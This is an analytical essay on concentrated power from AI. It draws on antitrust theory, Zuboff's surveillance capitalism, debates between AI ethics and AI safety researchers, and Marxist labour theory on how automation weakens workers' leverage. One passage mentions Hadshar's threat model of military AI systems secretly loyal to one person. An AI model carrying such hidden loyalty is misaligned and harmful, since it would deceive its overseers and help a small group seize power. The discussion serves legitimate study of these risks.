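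In September Nvidia also confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the main site where developers share AI models that anyone can download. The Next Web, in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (2026), reported that Nvidia had promised to leave the site open. Nvidia has a good reason to keep that promise, since people who download models need chips to run them, but it has less reason to make those models run equally well on a competitor's chips. In 2023 Vipra and Korinek listed Google, Amazon, Intel, AMD and Nvidia among Hugging Face's investors, so the purchase would give Nvidia ownership of a site in which its rivals also held stakes.

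The capital required keeps most newcomers out of cloud computing. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital investment in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Meta mostly builds for itself, and not all of the money is for AI, but the total is about thirty times what the other three had reportedly invested in OpenAI and Anthropic by January 2025. Some outsiders have entered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026.

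Model developers have grown far more than AI Now expected in 2025, when it wrote that the industry was a bubble and that no profitable uses of AI were even on the horizon. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue had passed $65 billion a year by the end of July, and other press reports put OpenAI's above $40 billion. These figures don't show that either company is profitable, and both still depend on other companies' chips and data centres. But suppliers have to bargain with customers of that size, so comparing them to barnacles no longer fits well.

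In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman warn that the many new AI applications run on technology from a small oligopoly, so the part of the industry that looks most competitive is less competitive than it seems. Vipra and Korinek had pointed out that a model's owner can cut off a business that depends on the model. In August 2026, after Musk's company SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular programming tool, OpenAI announced that it intended to cut off Cursor's access to its models. How much this hurts Cursor depends on whether another company's model will do nearly as well.

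The lead among frontier AI models can change within weeks. On September 7, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 53 points on an index from Artificial Analysis, which combines the results of several tests. By September 29, another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, led with 58. On a different index, from Epoch AI, OpenAI's models set the top score in March 2023, August 2025 and September 2026. Other companies may well have led in between, but these three dates suggest that OpenAI has been hard to displace for long.

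The best models that anyone can download are some way behind. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, reports a score of 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with two other Chinese models one or two points lower. The order changes quickly and at least three companies are almost tied, so a newcomer can evidently catch up.

This is close to what Vipra and Korinek predicted, with a few companies at the front and many others behind them. It fits less well with Posner's essay, whose summary calls extreme concentration "all but inevitable" because of collusion. Companies that overtake each other this often are at least not colluding to hold back their models. But only a handful of companies are competing, and they mostly depend on the same few suppliers. Frequent changes in the lead do little to ease the worry that a small group will make most of the important decisions.

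### What monopoly theory leaves out

The standard theory of monopoly is about prices. A company with market power charges a price P above c, the cost of supplying one more unit, and in the simplest model its most profitable mark-up is:

(P − c)/P = 1/e

Here e measures how sharply customers cut back when the price rises. If e is 2, half of the price is mark-up; if e is 10, because customers can easily switch to a rival, only a tenth is. The theory therefore explains why a company would spend heavily to keep rivals out, and why it would lobby. Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that use general-purpose models instead of the companies that make them. They also warn that when the heads of AI companies ask for regulation, the rules may burden small competitors most, although a rule that suits a large company can still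 be a good one.

The formula has no term for the number of people who have to agree to work for the company. A monopolist with a hundred thousand employees would set its prices the same way as one with ten if their costs were the same, but the dependence argument is about that difference in the number of employees.

Posner's leading example shows this. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board had to take him back. Posner treats the threat as a kind of collusion to bring about a merger that would have violated the spirit of antitrust law and perhaps the law itself. The employees could also overrule a board with formal authority over them because the company was worth little without them. If AI systems had been doing the research, the board could have let them go. An anonymous commenter on interest.co.nz, a New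 Zealand site that republished the essay, made a similar point: the banks and railways of the Gilded Age needed people to make decisions and do the work, whereas this octopus "can grow itself".

Antitrust law covers employers' power over workers, as the case about poaching engineers shows. An employer with few competitors can pay less because its staff have few other places to work. But this power matters only while the employer wants workers. If it wants none, adding more employers that also want none would not raise wages.

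Competition could even make things worse. If regulators split up every layer of the industry and dozens of companies sold excellent AI at cost, employers would replace people sooner than if a monopolist kept the price high. Vipra and Korinek note that a monopolist's tendency to sell too little could be a benefit if AI causes unemployment. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, works through competition between firms and between states, so it could happen without any monopoly and can't simply be monopoly under another name.

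The renaming objection is much stronger against power concentration. In one of Hadshar's three routes, people grow rich enough to sway or bypass governments, and Posner's octopus, which squeezes politicians and consumers alike, depicts this. Critics of monopoly have always cared about more than prices. AI Now observed in 2023 that many governments had relied on Big Tech's systems for basic functions during the pandemic. Such reliance gives a company leverage over a state without any lobbying.

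Of the antitrust arguments, Vipra and Korinek's comes closest to identifying a new risk. They write that online platforms replaced marketplaces, while foundation models replace "cognitive functions". In their example, if a model did nearly all web design far more cheaply than people, designers would leave the trade, and the model's owner might eventually hold the only store of knowledge about how to do it. A railway monopoly could ruin farmers by overcharging them, but it did not take over the knowledge of how to farm.

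The theory has least to offer on the use of force. A company with a small share of a competitive market could still supply the military systems Hadshar describes, which are secretly loyal to one person, and a regulator who looked only at market shares would see nothing wrong. Antitrust also depends on the state being stronger than the company. Mehta can order Google to share its data because Google expects officials to enforce the order, and Google has responded by appealing.

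## Surveillance capitalism: power from data about people

Google charges nothing for a search, so a theory based on high prices explains little of its power over users. In *Big other* (2015), the management scholar Shoshana Zuboff argued that Google and companies like it also get power from what they know about people. She named their business surveillance capitalism and described its aim as predicting and changing human behaviour to make money. A later article by Zuboff (2019) summarises the main argument of her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, published the same year.

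### From search logs to steering

Google at first used its records of people's searches only to improve its search engine, so the value of the data went back to users as better results. In 2001, after the dot-com crash, investors wanted more revenue, and Google began using the same records to match advertisements to the people most likely to click on them. Zuboff calls data beyond what a company needs to improve its service "behavioural surplus". The company uses this surplus to predict what people will do now, soon or later, and sells the predictions to other businesses. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004.

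More data improves predictions, so companies compete to collect more data of more kinds. They moved from collecting data about searches to collecting it about homes, cars and bodies. Google's parent company, for example, owns Nest, which makes a thermostat that learns a household's habits. Two London scholars calculated that a buyer who used the thermostat with other connected devices and apps would need to review nearly a thousand contracts.

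The most reliable way to predict what people will do is to influence them to do it. Suppose a shop makes $20 on each pair of running shoes. If it advertises to 1,000 people at random and ten buy a pair, it makes $200, so it would pay at most 20 cents per viewer. If it uses data to pick 1,000 people of whom 30 will buy, each viewer is worth 60 cents. If it also shows them the advertisement just as they finish a run and feel elated, and 50 buy, each viewer is worth $1. The additional 40 cents comes from changing what people do, and Zuboff calls such gains "economies of action". Her examples include a purchase button timed to a runner's endorphins, and the game Pokémon Go, which led players to restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits.

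Zuboff has better evidence that companies want to steer people than that they are good at it. Some of it comes from people who build or run such systems and have reason to exaggerate. The chief data scientist of a drugstore chain told her that the technology could make people do things, "even if it's just five percent of people". She also cites an experiment in which Facebook's researchers altered the emotional content of users' news feeds and concluded that moods spread online. But the change in what those users wrote was very small. An effect of that size may be profitable across a billion users, but it falls far short of control over an individual.

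### Instrumentarian power

Zuboff calls the power that companies gain in this way "instrumentarian". The word refers both to the instruments that measure and modify behaviour and to the treatment of people as instruments of someone else's profit. She contrasts it with the power of totalitarian regimes, which relied on violence and wanted to remake people's souls. A company with instrumentarian power has no doctrine to impose and doesn't care what its users believe, as long as they behave in ways that it can record and sell.

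She also argues that companies have taken over the right to decide what stays secret, and that they use it to hide their own methods. She therefore rejects the usual complaint that privacy is disappearing. Her theory is partly about concentrated power, since a right that many people used to hold has passed to a few firms.

Governments usually care what people think. Zuboff argues in *The Coup We Are Not Talking About* that an unwritten American doctrine of "surveillance exceptionalism" let internet companies collect data without democratic oversight, and that intelligence agencies benefited. In 2013 the CIA's chief technology officer described the agency's mission as collecting everything and keeping it forever, and credited Google, Facebook and the exercise-tracker maker Fitbit with making this possible. The same year Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed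 how closely the agencies and the technology companies worked together.

The contrast with totalitarian power is much less reassuring once a security service has the data. A company that learns that a woman reads about strikes may try to sell her a book about them, but a secret police force with the same information may put her on a list. The company has no interest in punishing her, but the police can use the system it built to find her.

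### An earlier dispute about novelty

Zuboff insists that surveillance capitalism is unprecedented, and critics responded much as critics now respond to warnings about AI-enabled power concentration. A reviewer for the London School of Economics blog site (2019) pointed out that she calls surveillance capitalism incomparable to totalitarianism and behaviourism but keeps comparing it to both.

The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias call the extraction of personal data "data colonialism". In *Data Colonialism* they argue that data, unlike oil, do not occur in nature and have to be taken from daily life, and that this taking makes exploitation seem normal, as colonialism once did. Couldry and Mejias (2022) share Zuboff's concern with the extraction of value from people's lives, but place it within the centuries-old relationship between colonialism and capitalism. A reviewer of their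 book for LSE summed up their view as the expansion of an existing frontier. Even Zuboff compares internet users to native peoples whose claims have vanished from the map. The comparison describes how data are taken better than it describes the harm, since colonised peoples lost their land and often their lives, while people who give up data usually get a useful service.

The best-known criticism from the left came from the writer Evgeny Morozov (2019) in *Capitalism's New Clothes*. According to the essay's subtitle, Zuboff emphasises surveillance at the expense of capitalism. Morozov, who calls her "a reformist, not a revolutionary", grants that she shows in detail why companies that depend on advertising want ever more data. But he objects that she explains only the value that comes from behavioural surplus, and not how the digital economy as a whole produces value. Without that broader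 explanation, nobody can judge her assumption that surveillance capitalism is the worst kind of digital capitalism. For example, a delivery company that collected no more data than it needed would look fairly healthy on Zuboff's theory, even if it underpaid its drivers and ruined local shops. Morozov thinks a theory should explain the ordinary pursuit of profit, and he sees collecting data as one way of pursuing it.

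The dispute was largely about what capitalism was like before surveillance capitalism. Zuboff compares Google with Ford and General Motors, which needed huge numbers of workers and customers and, over time, gave them steady jobs, rising wages and affordable goods. Google's ability to do without that bargain is a real break if the bargain was typical of capitalism, but looks more like a return to normal if it was an exception that unions and governments forced on companies for a few decades. Zuboff concedes that globalisation and the pursuit of shareholder value had done much to destroy the bargain since the 1980s.

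The two sides disagree less about what Google does than about why it matters. Google's motive is old, as Morozov maintains, but no earlier business could watch billions of people continuously and adjust what each of them saw. If only the motive mattered, old remedies such as strikes and boycotts should work. Zuboff thinks they may not, because Google's users are neither its workers nor, mostly, its customers.

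### The theory applied to AI

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging app Signal and a former Google employee, has done much to connect this theory to AI. In an interview that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she describes the big companies' AI as statistical systems trained on data gathered through surveillance. AI Now Institute's *What is AI?* summarises her history of the field, which links AI's rise to the privatisation of the internet and the growth of surveillance advertising. She was calling surveillance an existential danger before ChatGPT came out. The Star's *Surveillance 'existential' danger of tech, says Signal boss* (2022) reports that she used the phrase about people who place their thoughts, locations and networks of friends in the hands of "corporate and state surveillance actors".

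In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) draws on Zuboff and Whittaker to argue that warnings about superintelligence distract people from surveillance capitalism and concentrated computing power. He quotes Whittaker as telling the Web Summit conference in Lisbon in November 2025 that AI is already killing people through unemployment, surveillance, disinformation and the concentration of power. His only source for the quotation is a general web address for the event's livestream, and he paraphrases Zuboff's 2025 views from an interview without quoting her, so both statements remain unconfirmed. In an undated article, the conference's organiser attributes to Whittaker the milder remark that AI is the product of "significantly concentrated resources" in the hands of large companies.

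El Louadi lists concentrated power among the risks people can already observe, and misaligned superintelligence among the speculative ones. His complaint is therefore mainly about misalignment, and he could agree with much of what Hadshar writes about a small group gaining control. But he disagrees with her about the reason, and thinks AI companies are worth so much because investors expect them to have exclusive access to the behavioural data of billions of people.

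That explanation suits Google and Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, better than it suits Anthropic, whose customers mainly pay for work its models do, such as programming. The theory better fits how AI models are made. Developers trained them on enormous amounts of writing, much of which they took without asking, just as Zuboff says Google took search records. But they used it to build systems that can write and program, while Google used its records to predict what people would buy. A company that sells the work of such systems needs less from the public than one that sells advertisers access to shoppers.

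### What companies still need from people

Zuboff made her own dependence argument ten years before *Gradual Disempowerment*. She noted that the three largest Detroit carmakers took in $250 billion with 1.2 million employees in 1990, while the three largest Silicon Valley companies took in almost as much with 137,000 in 2014. Like Garfinkel later, she drew on Acemoglu and Robinson, and concluded that Google, unlike the elites of nineteenth-century Britain, could resist popular demands without risking its fortune. She added in 2019 that surveillance companies no longer rely on people as consumers either, because their real customers are other businesses. Meanwhile, people have come to depend on the companies so much that some Americans call the emergency services when Facebook stops working.

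She is right about jobs but overstates the case about consumers. The shoe shop pays $1 per viewer only because some viewers have $100 to spend on shoes. If all the viewers lost their wages and had no other income, even accurate predictions of what they would buy would be worthless. Surveillance capitalism therefore depends on people both as sources of data and, indirectly, as buyers.

In Kulveit and colleagues' extreme case, the economy may have little need for people. A company whose AI systems design mining equipment for automated mines has no use for anybody's search history. Zuboff fears companies that take too close an interest in people, whereas disempowerment would leave companies with little reason to take any interest, so it is hard to treat gradual disempowerment as surveillance capitalism under a new name. The same company could still contribute to both for years, showing advertisements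 to people who still have jobs while it automates those jobs.

The two fears overlap when monitoring makes resistance harder, although monitoring can also provoke resistance. The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* describes how teachers in West Virginia objected to Go365, a health-tracking app. Teachers who earned fewer than 3,000 points in a year would have had to pay $25 a month and face higher health insurance deductibles. Officials made the program voluntary before the teachers went on strike, but anger about it still helped set off the strike. Officials later dropped the program. The teachers had leverage because the schools could not open without them.

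But a strike needs organisers, and monitoring can expose them. If twenty people are organising 20,000 teachers, a state that reads their messages can dismiss the twenty before the strike begins, even though it could not replace all 20,000. People could therefore lose much of their leverage while employers and governments still need their work.

Some evidence suggests that people become more cautious when they think somebody is watching. Zuboff's *Big other* cites a 2014 study by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, which found that after Snowden's revelations people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the American government. This shows that surveillance can discourage people from looking for information, but not how many would still take a much larger risk, such as joining a banned union.

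Until recently, surveillance also needed many watchers. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had roughly 90,000 staff and about twice as many informers in a country of 16 million people, and it still failed to stop the protests that brought the regime down. Computers have long been able to store far more than any police force could read. AI that understands ordinary conversation could read all of it, removing a limit that every earlier secret police faced. AI could also replace some of the people who might object to the surveillance. Snowden could reveal the NSA's programmes because the agency needed contractors like him to run its computers.

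## What AI ethics researchers said about power, and when

From 2020, another group of researchers, working in AI ethics, looked beyond surveillance and wrote about the power that AI gives to whoever builds and uses it. Their field focuses on present injustice and on holding developers to account. Many of the people who now warn of power concentration and gradual disempowerment come from AI safety, an overlapping field that focuses on severe harm from advanced systems. This has led to a complaint that AI ethics researchers raised the concern first, others set it aside, and it then came back under a new name with more money and attention.

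### The record from 2020 to 2023

In the title of a one-page *Nature* article in 2020, the computer scientist Pratyusha Kalluri told readers to ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair. According to a later summary by Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), she argued that the core values of machine learning match those of the most privileged people and wanted models that would shift power to the least powerful.

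In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, could become too big. They warned that training on huge amounts of text gives too much weight to the views of dominant groups and can harm marginalised people. They also wanted developers to weigh the environmental impact and financial cost before building a model. The paper became famous partly because of Timnit Gebru's departure from Google, where she co-directed the ethics team. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired her after she refused to take her name off the paper. Google maintained that she had resigned.

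Later that year, in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that the celebrated "advances" in AI came mainly from data and computing power held by a few companies. Universities that want to study such systems depend on the same companies, which can therefore influence what the public learns about AI. She compared this to the Cold War, when the American military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. She also accused technology companies of neutralising criticism by funding their weakest critics.

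Birhane and colleagues examined the 100 most cited papers from two leading machine-learning conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and recorded which qualities the papers presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of them and efficiency in 84%, while none mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only two mentioned possible harm. The share with an author from a big technology company rose from 13% in 2008 and 2009 to 47% in 2018 and 2019. Including papers that such companies funded, the share rose from 21% to 66%.

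Birhane and colleagues argue that the papers define performance and efficiency, which sound neutral, in ways that centralise power by mostly benefiting people who are already powerful. High performance usually requires very large datasets, which few organisations can afford to collect. Efficiency could mean that a model runs on a cheap computer, but of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15% valued using few resources. Many treated efficiency as a way to build something bigger. The figures are good evidence about who did the research and how they justified it. The conclusion about power involves more interpretation, since a clinic benefits from an accurate model as much as a spy agency does, and researchers may care about justice without mentioning it in a short technical paper.

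The dispute reached a much wider public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Its letter cited *Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors replied three days later in a statement published by the DAIR Institute (2023). They wrote that the harms of AI result from the actions of people and corporations, and they asked for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They listed the concentration of power in a few hands among the harms ignored in the letter. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, and Margaret Mitchell, one of the researchers who replied, said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

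In May, Thomas (2023) published a talk from late 2021 as *The real risk of AI is how it concentrates power*. It gives examples of how fairly crude systems can do this. In France, an algorithm that decided food benefits made errors in at least 60,000 cases. One woman's case manager agreed that she deserved the money but had no power to restore it. In Australia, the Robodebt programme issued unlawful debts to hundreds of thousands of people on welfare. With automation it issued 20,000 debts a week, up from 20,000 a year when staff did more of the work. Thomas repeated Kalluri's question about power and argued that fairness is not enough. Police have used facial recognition to identify people protesting against the police, which she considers wrong even if the system recognises everyone equally well.

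That July, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson took a more conciliatory position in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They argued that technical research alone could not make advanced AI safe, and that safety also required a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. But they accepted that advanced AI poses potential as well as current dangers, so they were mainly disputing how to study safety.

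In November, Amba Kak, the head of AI Now, spoke to government leaders and AI executives at Britain's summit on AI safety. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, warned them against "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors" over the economy and social institutions. She made much the same argument as AI Now's reports on the AI market, but this time to people who could act on it. She also asked whose safety they had in mind, and said she was one of very few people from civil society in the room.

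### What they foresaw and what they doubted

These researchers anticipated much of the later concern about who controls AI. Whittaker and Kak both described a few companies gaining power over institutions that everyone relies on, which is close to Hadshar's economic route to power concentration. Whittaker's account of captured research also bears on the route in which people lose the ability to understand what is happening. The researchers were not writing about coups aided by military AI.

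Thomas's examples come close to the loss of implicit alignment that worries Kulveit and colleagues. The French case manager recognised an error and wanted to correct it, as people in such jobs often do, but the system had removed the discretion to do so. Robodebt removed a similar check, since a welfare office could once pursue only as many people as its staff had time for. A small part of what *Gradual Disempowerment* describes had therefore already happened, with software far simpler than a modern language model.

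The dependence argument also requires AI to become able to do most of the work that institutions need people for. AI ethics researchers generally didn't predict this, and several of the most prominent rejected the idea behind it. In an interview with Hao (2021), *Stop talking about AI ethics. It’s time to talk about power*, the researcher Kate Crawford called AI "neither artificial nor intelligent" because it is made from minerals, human labour and records of what people say and do. The pause letter had asked whether people should automate away all the jobs. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a reply from the researchers behind *Stochastic Parrots*, who accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds with "human-competitive intelligence".

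Some researchers were still sceptical of superintelligence in 2024. In the podcast *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the special issue of the journal *First Monday* under discussion, predicted that the future of AI would be "much more mundane" than a superintelligence, and that business practices and market needs would limit it.

AI ethics researchers' concerns about labour were mostly about exploitation. On the same podcast, Shazeda Ahmed said that the data annotators whose work makes it possible to train AI systems are badly paid and exposed to disturbing material. Annotators have some leverage, at least in principle, if AI depends on them, whereas the dependence argument is about people who have no leverage left.

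Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI scientist and former Google executive, came closest to the later warnings. She co-wrote a proposal from a Stanford institute that asked the American government to invest $120 billion in education, research and entrepreneurship. According to VentureBeat's *AI ethics is all about power*, she feared wealth and power for an "elite few" and poverty, powerlessness and a lost sense of purpose for most of the world. Her description fits the outcome in the later warnings well, but she attributed it to a failure to use AI responsibly and share the gains, and did not argue that the powerful would stop needing everyone else.

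The objection that these are old problems renamed is right about corporate control of AI, which AI ethics researchers had described in detail before 2025. It doesn't work for the claim about labour, because these researchers did not expect anyone to build machines that could replace most workers, and so can hardly have predicted the effects of such machines. Because of that scepticism, their warnings apply even if AI never replaces most workers. A government can still use a bad algorithm to take money from people who have no way to appeal.

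### Who set the concern aside, and who paid for its return

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) give the fullest account of the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety in *Views on AI aren't binary*, and think the division is exaggerated. They report that people in AI ethics have struggled for attention and funding, and that some have suffered professionally for raising problems, often at companies that now invest heavily in AI safety or at least claim to care about it. Some people in AI safety have reportedly dismissed AI ethics concerns as "pet issues". Bristow and colleagues withheld the source of that phrase and some other references to protect individuals, so readers can't easily judge how typical it was.

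Further evidence suggests that people set the concern aside. Metcalf and his co-editor, Jenna Burrell, assembled their special issue from papers about power that had not been published elsewhere. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had often told authors something like "don't name power". But the editors had sought out unpublished papers, so their experience doesn't show how often computer-science journals and conferences reject such work, and reviewers may have had other reasons for rejecting it.

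Gebru's departure from Google is more striking, but Google and the reviewers who discouraged talk of power are not the people who later wrote about gradual disempowerment. Some people did pay attention to the concern. *Nature* published Kalluri, and Kak spoke to government leaders. In a chapter for the OECD, Mateos-Garcia cited *Stochastic Parrots* and Whittaker on corporations' excessive influence over AI research.

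AI safety researchers were also developing their own ideas about power. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article came out in 2019, a year before Kalluri's, and Garfinkel's essay on democracy came out in 2021, the same year as *Stochastic Parrots*. The two fields seem to have worked in parallel at least some of the time, which gives ethics researchers less reason to complain than if safety researchers had taken their ideas and renamed them.

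The claim about money is the hardest to assess. Metcalf said that non-profits connected to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of AI safety, spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Lazar and Nelson noted that Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced AI, and that large AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their current systems. These figures suggest that AI safety was well funded, although Bristow and colleagues mention that some people in the field dispute that there is an imbalance. But the figures date from 2023 and 2024 and cover AI safety as a whole, so they don't show that anyone paid more for work on concentrated power once AI safety organisations adopted the subject.

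Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety, also paid for a fellowship that supported Kalluri's work on the study of machine-learning papers. A single fellowship is small next to £100 million, but it complicates the picture of two rival camps.

Meanwhile, AI ethics researchers have continued to study power under its old name. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI companies influence the governments that are supposed to regulate them. A summary by the AI Accountability Lab lists lobbying, political donations, retaliation against whistleblowers and jobs for former policymakers, and reports that one of the most common patterns was portraying regulation as an obstacle to innovation.

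### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

A related complaint is that talk of human extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* asked people to drop the subject and discuss present risks instead, a request that *Big bang, low bar* (2024) disputes. Bristow and colleagues explain that some critics suspect companies of warning about a terrible future machine because it makes their products sound powerful and lets them call for regulation of that machine while avoiding questions about copyright or privacy today.

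Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

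The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, the rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18, though it should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from such harms.

The best support for the distraction claim came from the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests a few will seem to be confirmed by chance. After a statistical adjustment for this, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. In the larger third experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small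 enough to be chance. People in that experiment also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is fairly strong evidence that a few alarming headlines don't stop people from caring about bias or job losses. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and treats the distraction claim as false. Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

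Her caution is justified, because the complaint, as Bristow and colleagues describe it, is largely about regulators, academics and funders, who have to divide limited time and money. Newspaper readers can worry about two things at once without making that choice. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions, and their article concentrates on ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, although they also collected answers about support for AI policies. They did not study how governments or foundations spend their money.

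Even full accounts of that spending might not end the argument. Suppose a ministry spends £10 million on AI research, half of it on studying discrimination. It then becomes worried about extinction and raises the total to £30 million, with a quarter going to research on discrimination. That research now gets £7.5 million instead of £5 million, but its share has halved. An AI safety researcher could truthfully say that everyone gained, while an AI ethics researcher could truthfully say that her field had lost priority.

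Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when messages are about closer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. If they are right, even campaigners who care only about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

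Hoes and Gilardi found that participants' ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups. Concentrated power could belong to both, since a reader may think of a future dictator or of the company that already runs her office software. A warning about it might therefore affect people differently from a headline about either kind of risk.

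## Marx, labour-process theory and workers' power to stop production

Marxists have the strongest claim to have made the dependence argument long before AI researchers did. In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Karl Marx called machinery the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes. He cited James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who told an official inquiry that he had installed machine tools a boy could supervise in response to long strikes by engineers in 1851. Nasmyth cut the number of adult men he employed from 1,500 to 750 and made considerably more profit.

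Marx's leading example was the self-acting mule, a cotton-spinning machine that needed less skilled attention. Andrew Ure, who championed the factory owners, had promised in the 1830s that it would restore order among the workers. Marx mocked Ure but accepted his account of what the machine could do. The economic historian William Lazonick found in 1979 that it had done much less. In Lancashire, the men who minded the mules kept their jobs and their authority over younger assistants, and their union became one of the strongest in Britain. Employers clearly wanted machines that would break strikes, but the machines did not always have that effect.

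### The unemployed as a reserve

Machines can also weaken workers who keep their jobs. Later in *Capital*, Marx argues that capitalism continually produces more workers than it employs. He calls this surplus the industrial reserve army, and it holds down wages because employers can replace anyone who asks for more. In the 1850s, for example, so many farm labourers left the English countryside for railways, factories, mines and war that weekly wages in Wiltshire rose from seven shillings to eight. Farmers responded by buying more machinery, and soon they again had more labourers than they needed.

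Employers also need the reserve when business suddenly expands. Marx quotes Herman Merivale, a former Oxford professor, who warned that if Britain shipped its surplus workers abroad during a slump, it would take a generation to replace them once trade recovered. Marx therefore considered the unemployed a condition of capitalism's existence. AI could remove even this need for them, since a company with an unexpected order could run more copies of its software if it could get the chips. The dependence argument is about people employers might never need again, unlike Marx's unemployed, who could be rehired when business picked up.

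Marx came closest to imagining full automation in notebooks from 1858. In a passage now known as the *Fragment on Machines*, the worker stands beside the process as its "watchman and regulator", while science and machinery produce most of the wealth. Marx expected this to destroy capitalism. In his theory, the value of goods depends on the labour that goes into them, and profit comes from the hours people work beyond those needed to cover their wages. By reducing the need for labour, capitalists therefore undermine the source of their profits. Workers could then take over the machines and measure wealth by their free time.

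Even in this passage, Marx called labour "indispensable but subordinate", so the watchman could still stop the machine. Heinrich, in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, argues that the passage's conclusions depend on a one-sided idea of crisis and on flaws in Marx's basic concepts, which Marx had overcome by the time he wrote *Capital*. Most economists today also reject the theory of value behind the passage. If they are right, the owner of a fully automated factory can make a profit as long as somebody buys the goods, and automation alone would not bring down capitalism.

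### Taking knowledge away from workers

Harry Braverman asked how employers gain control over work at any given level of technology. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) became the founding text of labour-process theory, which studies how employers organise and control work. The retrospective *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital* recounts this history fifty years later.

Braverman built his argument on the work of Frederick Taylor, an engineer who spent 26 years from 1880 testing ways to cut metal. Taylor studied twelve variables, such as the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut, and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings for each job. Machinists who had relied on their own experience then had to follow instructions. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from execution, because managers plan the work and workers carry it out. Taylor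 said openly that he wanted cheaper men to run the machines.

A machinist who knows things his employer doesn't is hard to replace. Once a planning department has that knowledge, the employer can train a substitute quickly, and the machinist's threat to leave is weaker. Braverman stresses, however, that production still needs both the planners and the people who follow the plans. Taylor's method made individual workers easier to replace, but employers still needed workers as a group.

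AI developers who train models on records of human work are doing something similar to what Taylor did when he collected machinists' knowledge. Taylor still needed planners to use the knowledge and workers to obey them, while employers with an AI system that could both plan and do the work would need neither. Braverman wrote that managers subdivide mental work by the same rule as manual work, so he probably would not have been surprised that engineers and office staff could lose control of their jobs. He did not predict that employers could do without both mental and manual workers.

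Engineers sometimes have a choice about whose knowledge a machine will use. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* compares two ways of automating machine tools. General Electric's record-playback system, developed in 1946 and 1947, recorded a machinist's movements and repeated them. The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) chose numerical control, which turns a mathematical description of the part into commands for the cutting tool. The military spent $62 million developing it. The early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small companies. The developers had also underestimated the software because they did not realise how much machinists knew. According to Rough Type's *The politics of programming*, large companies rushed to adopt numerical control without giving the alternatives a chance.

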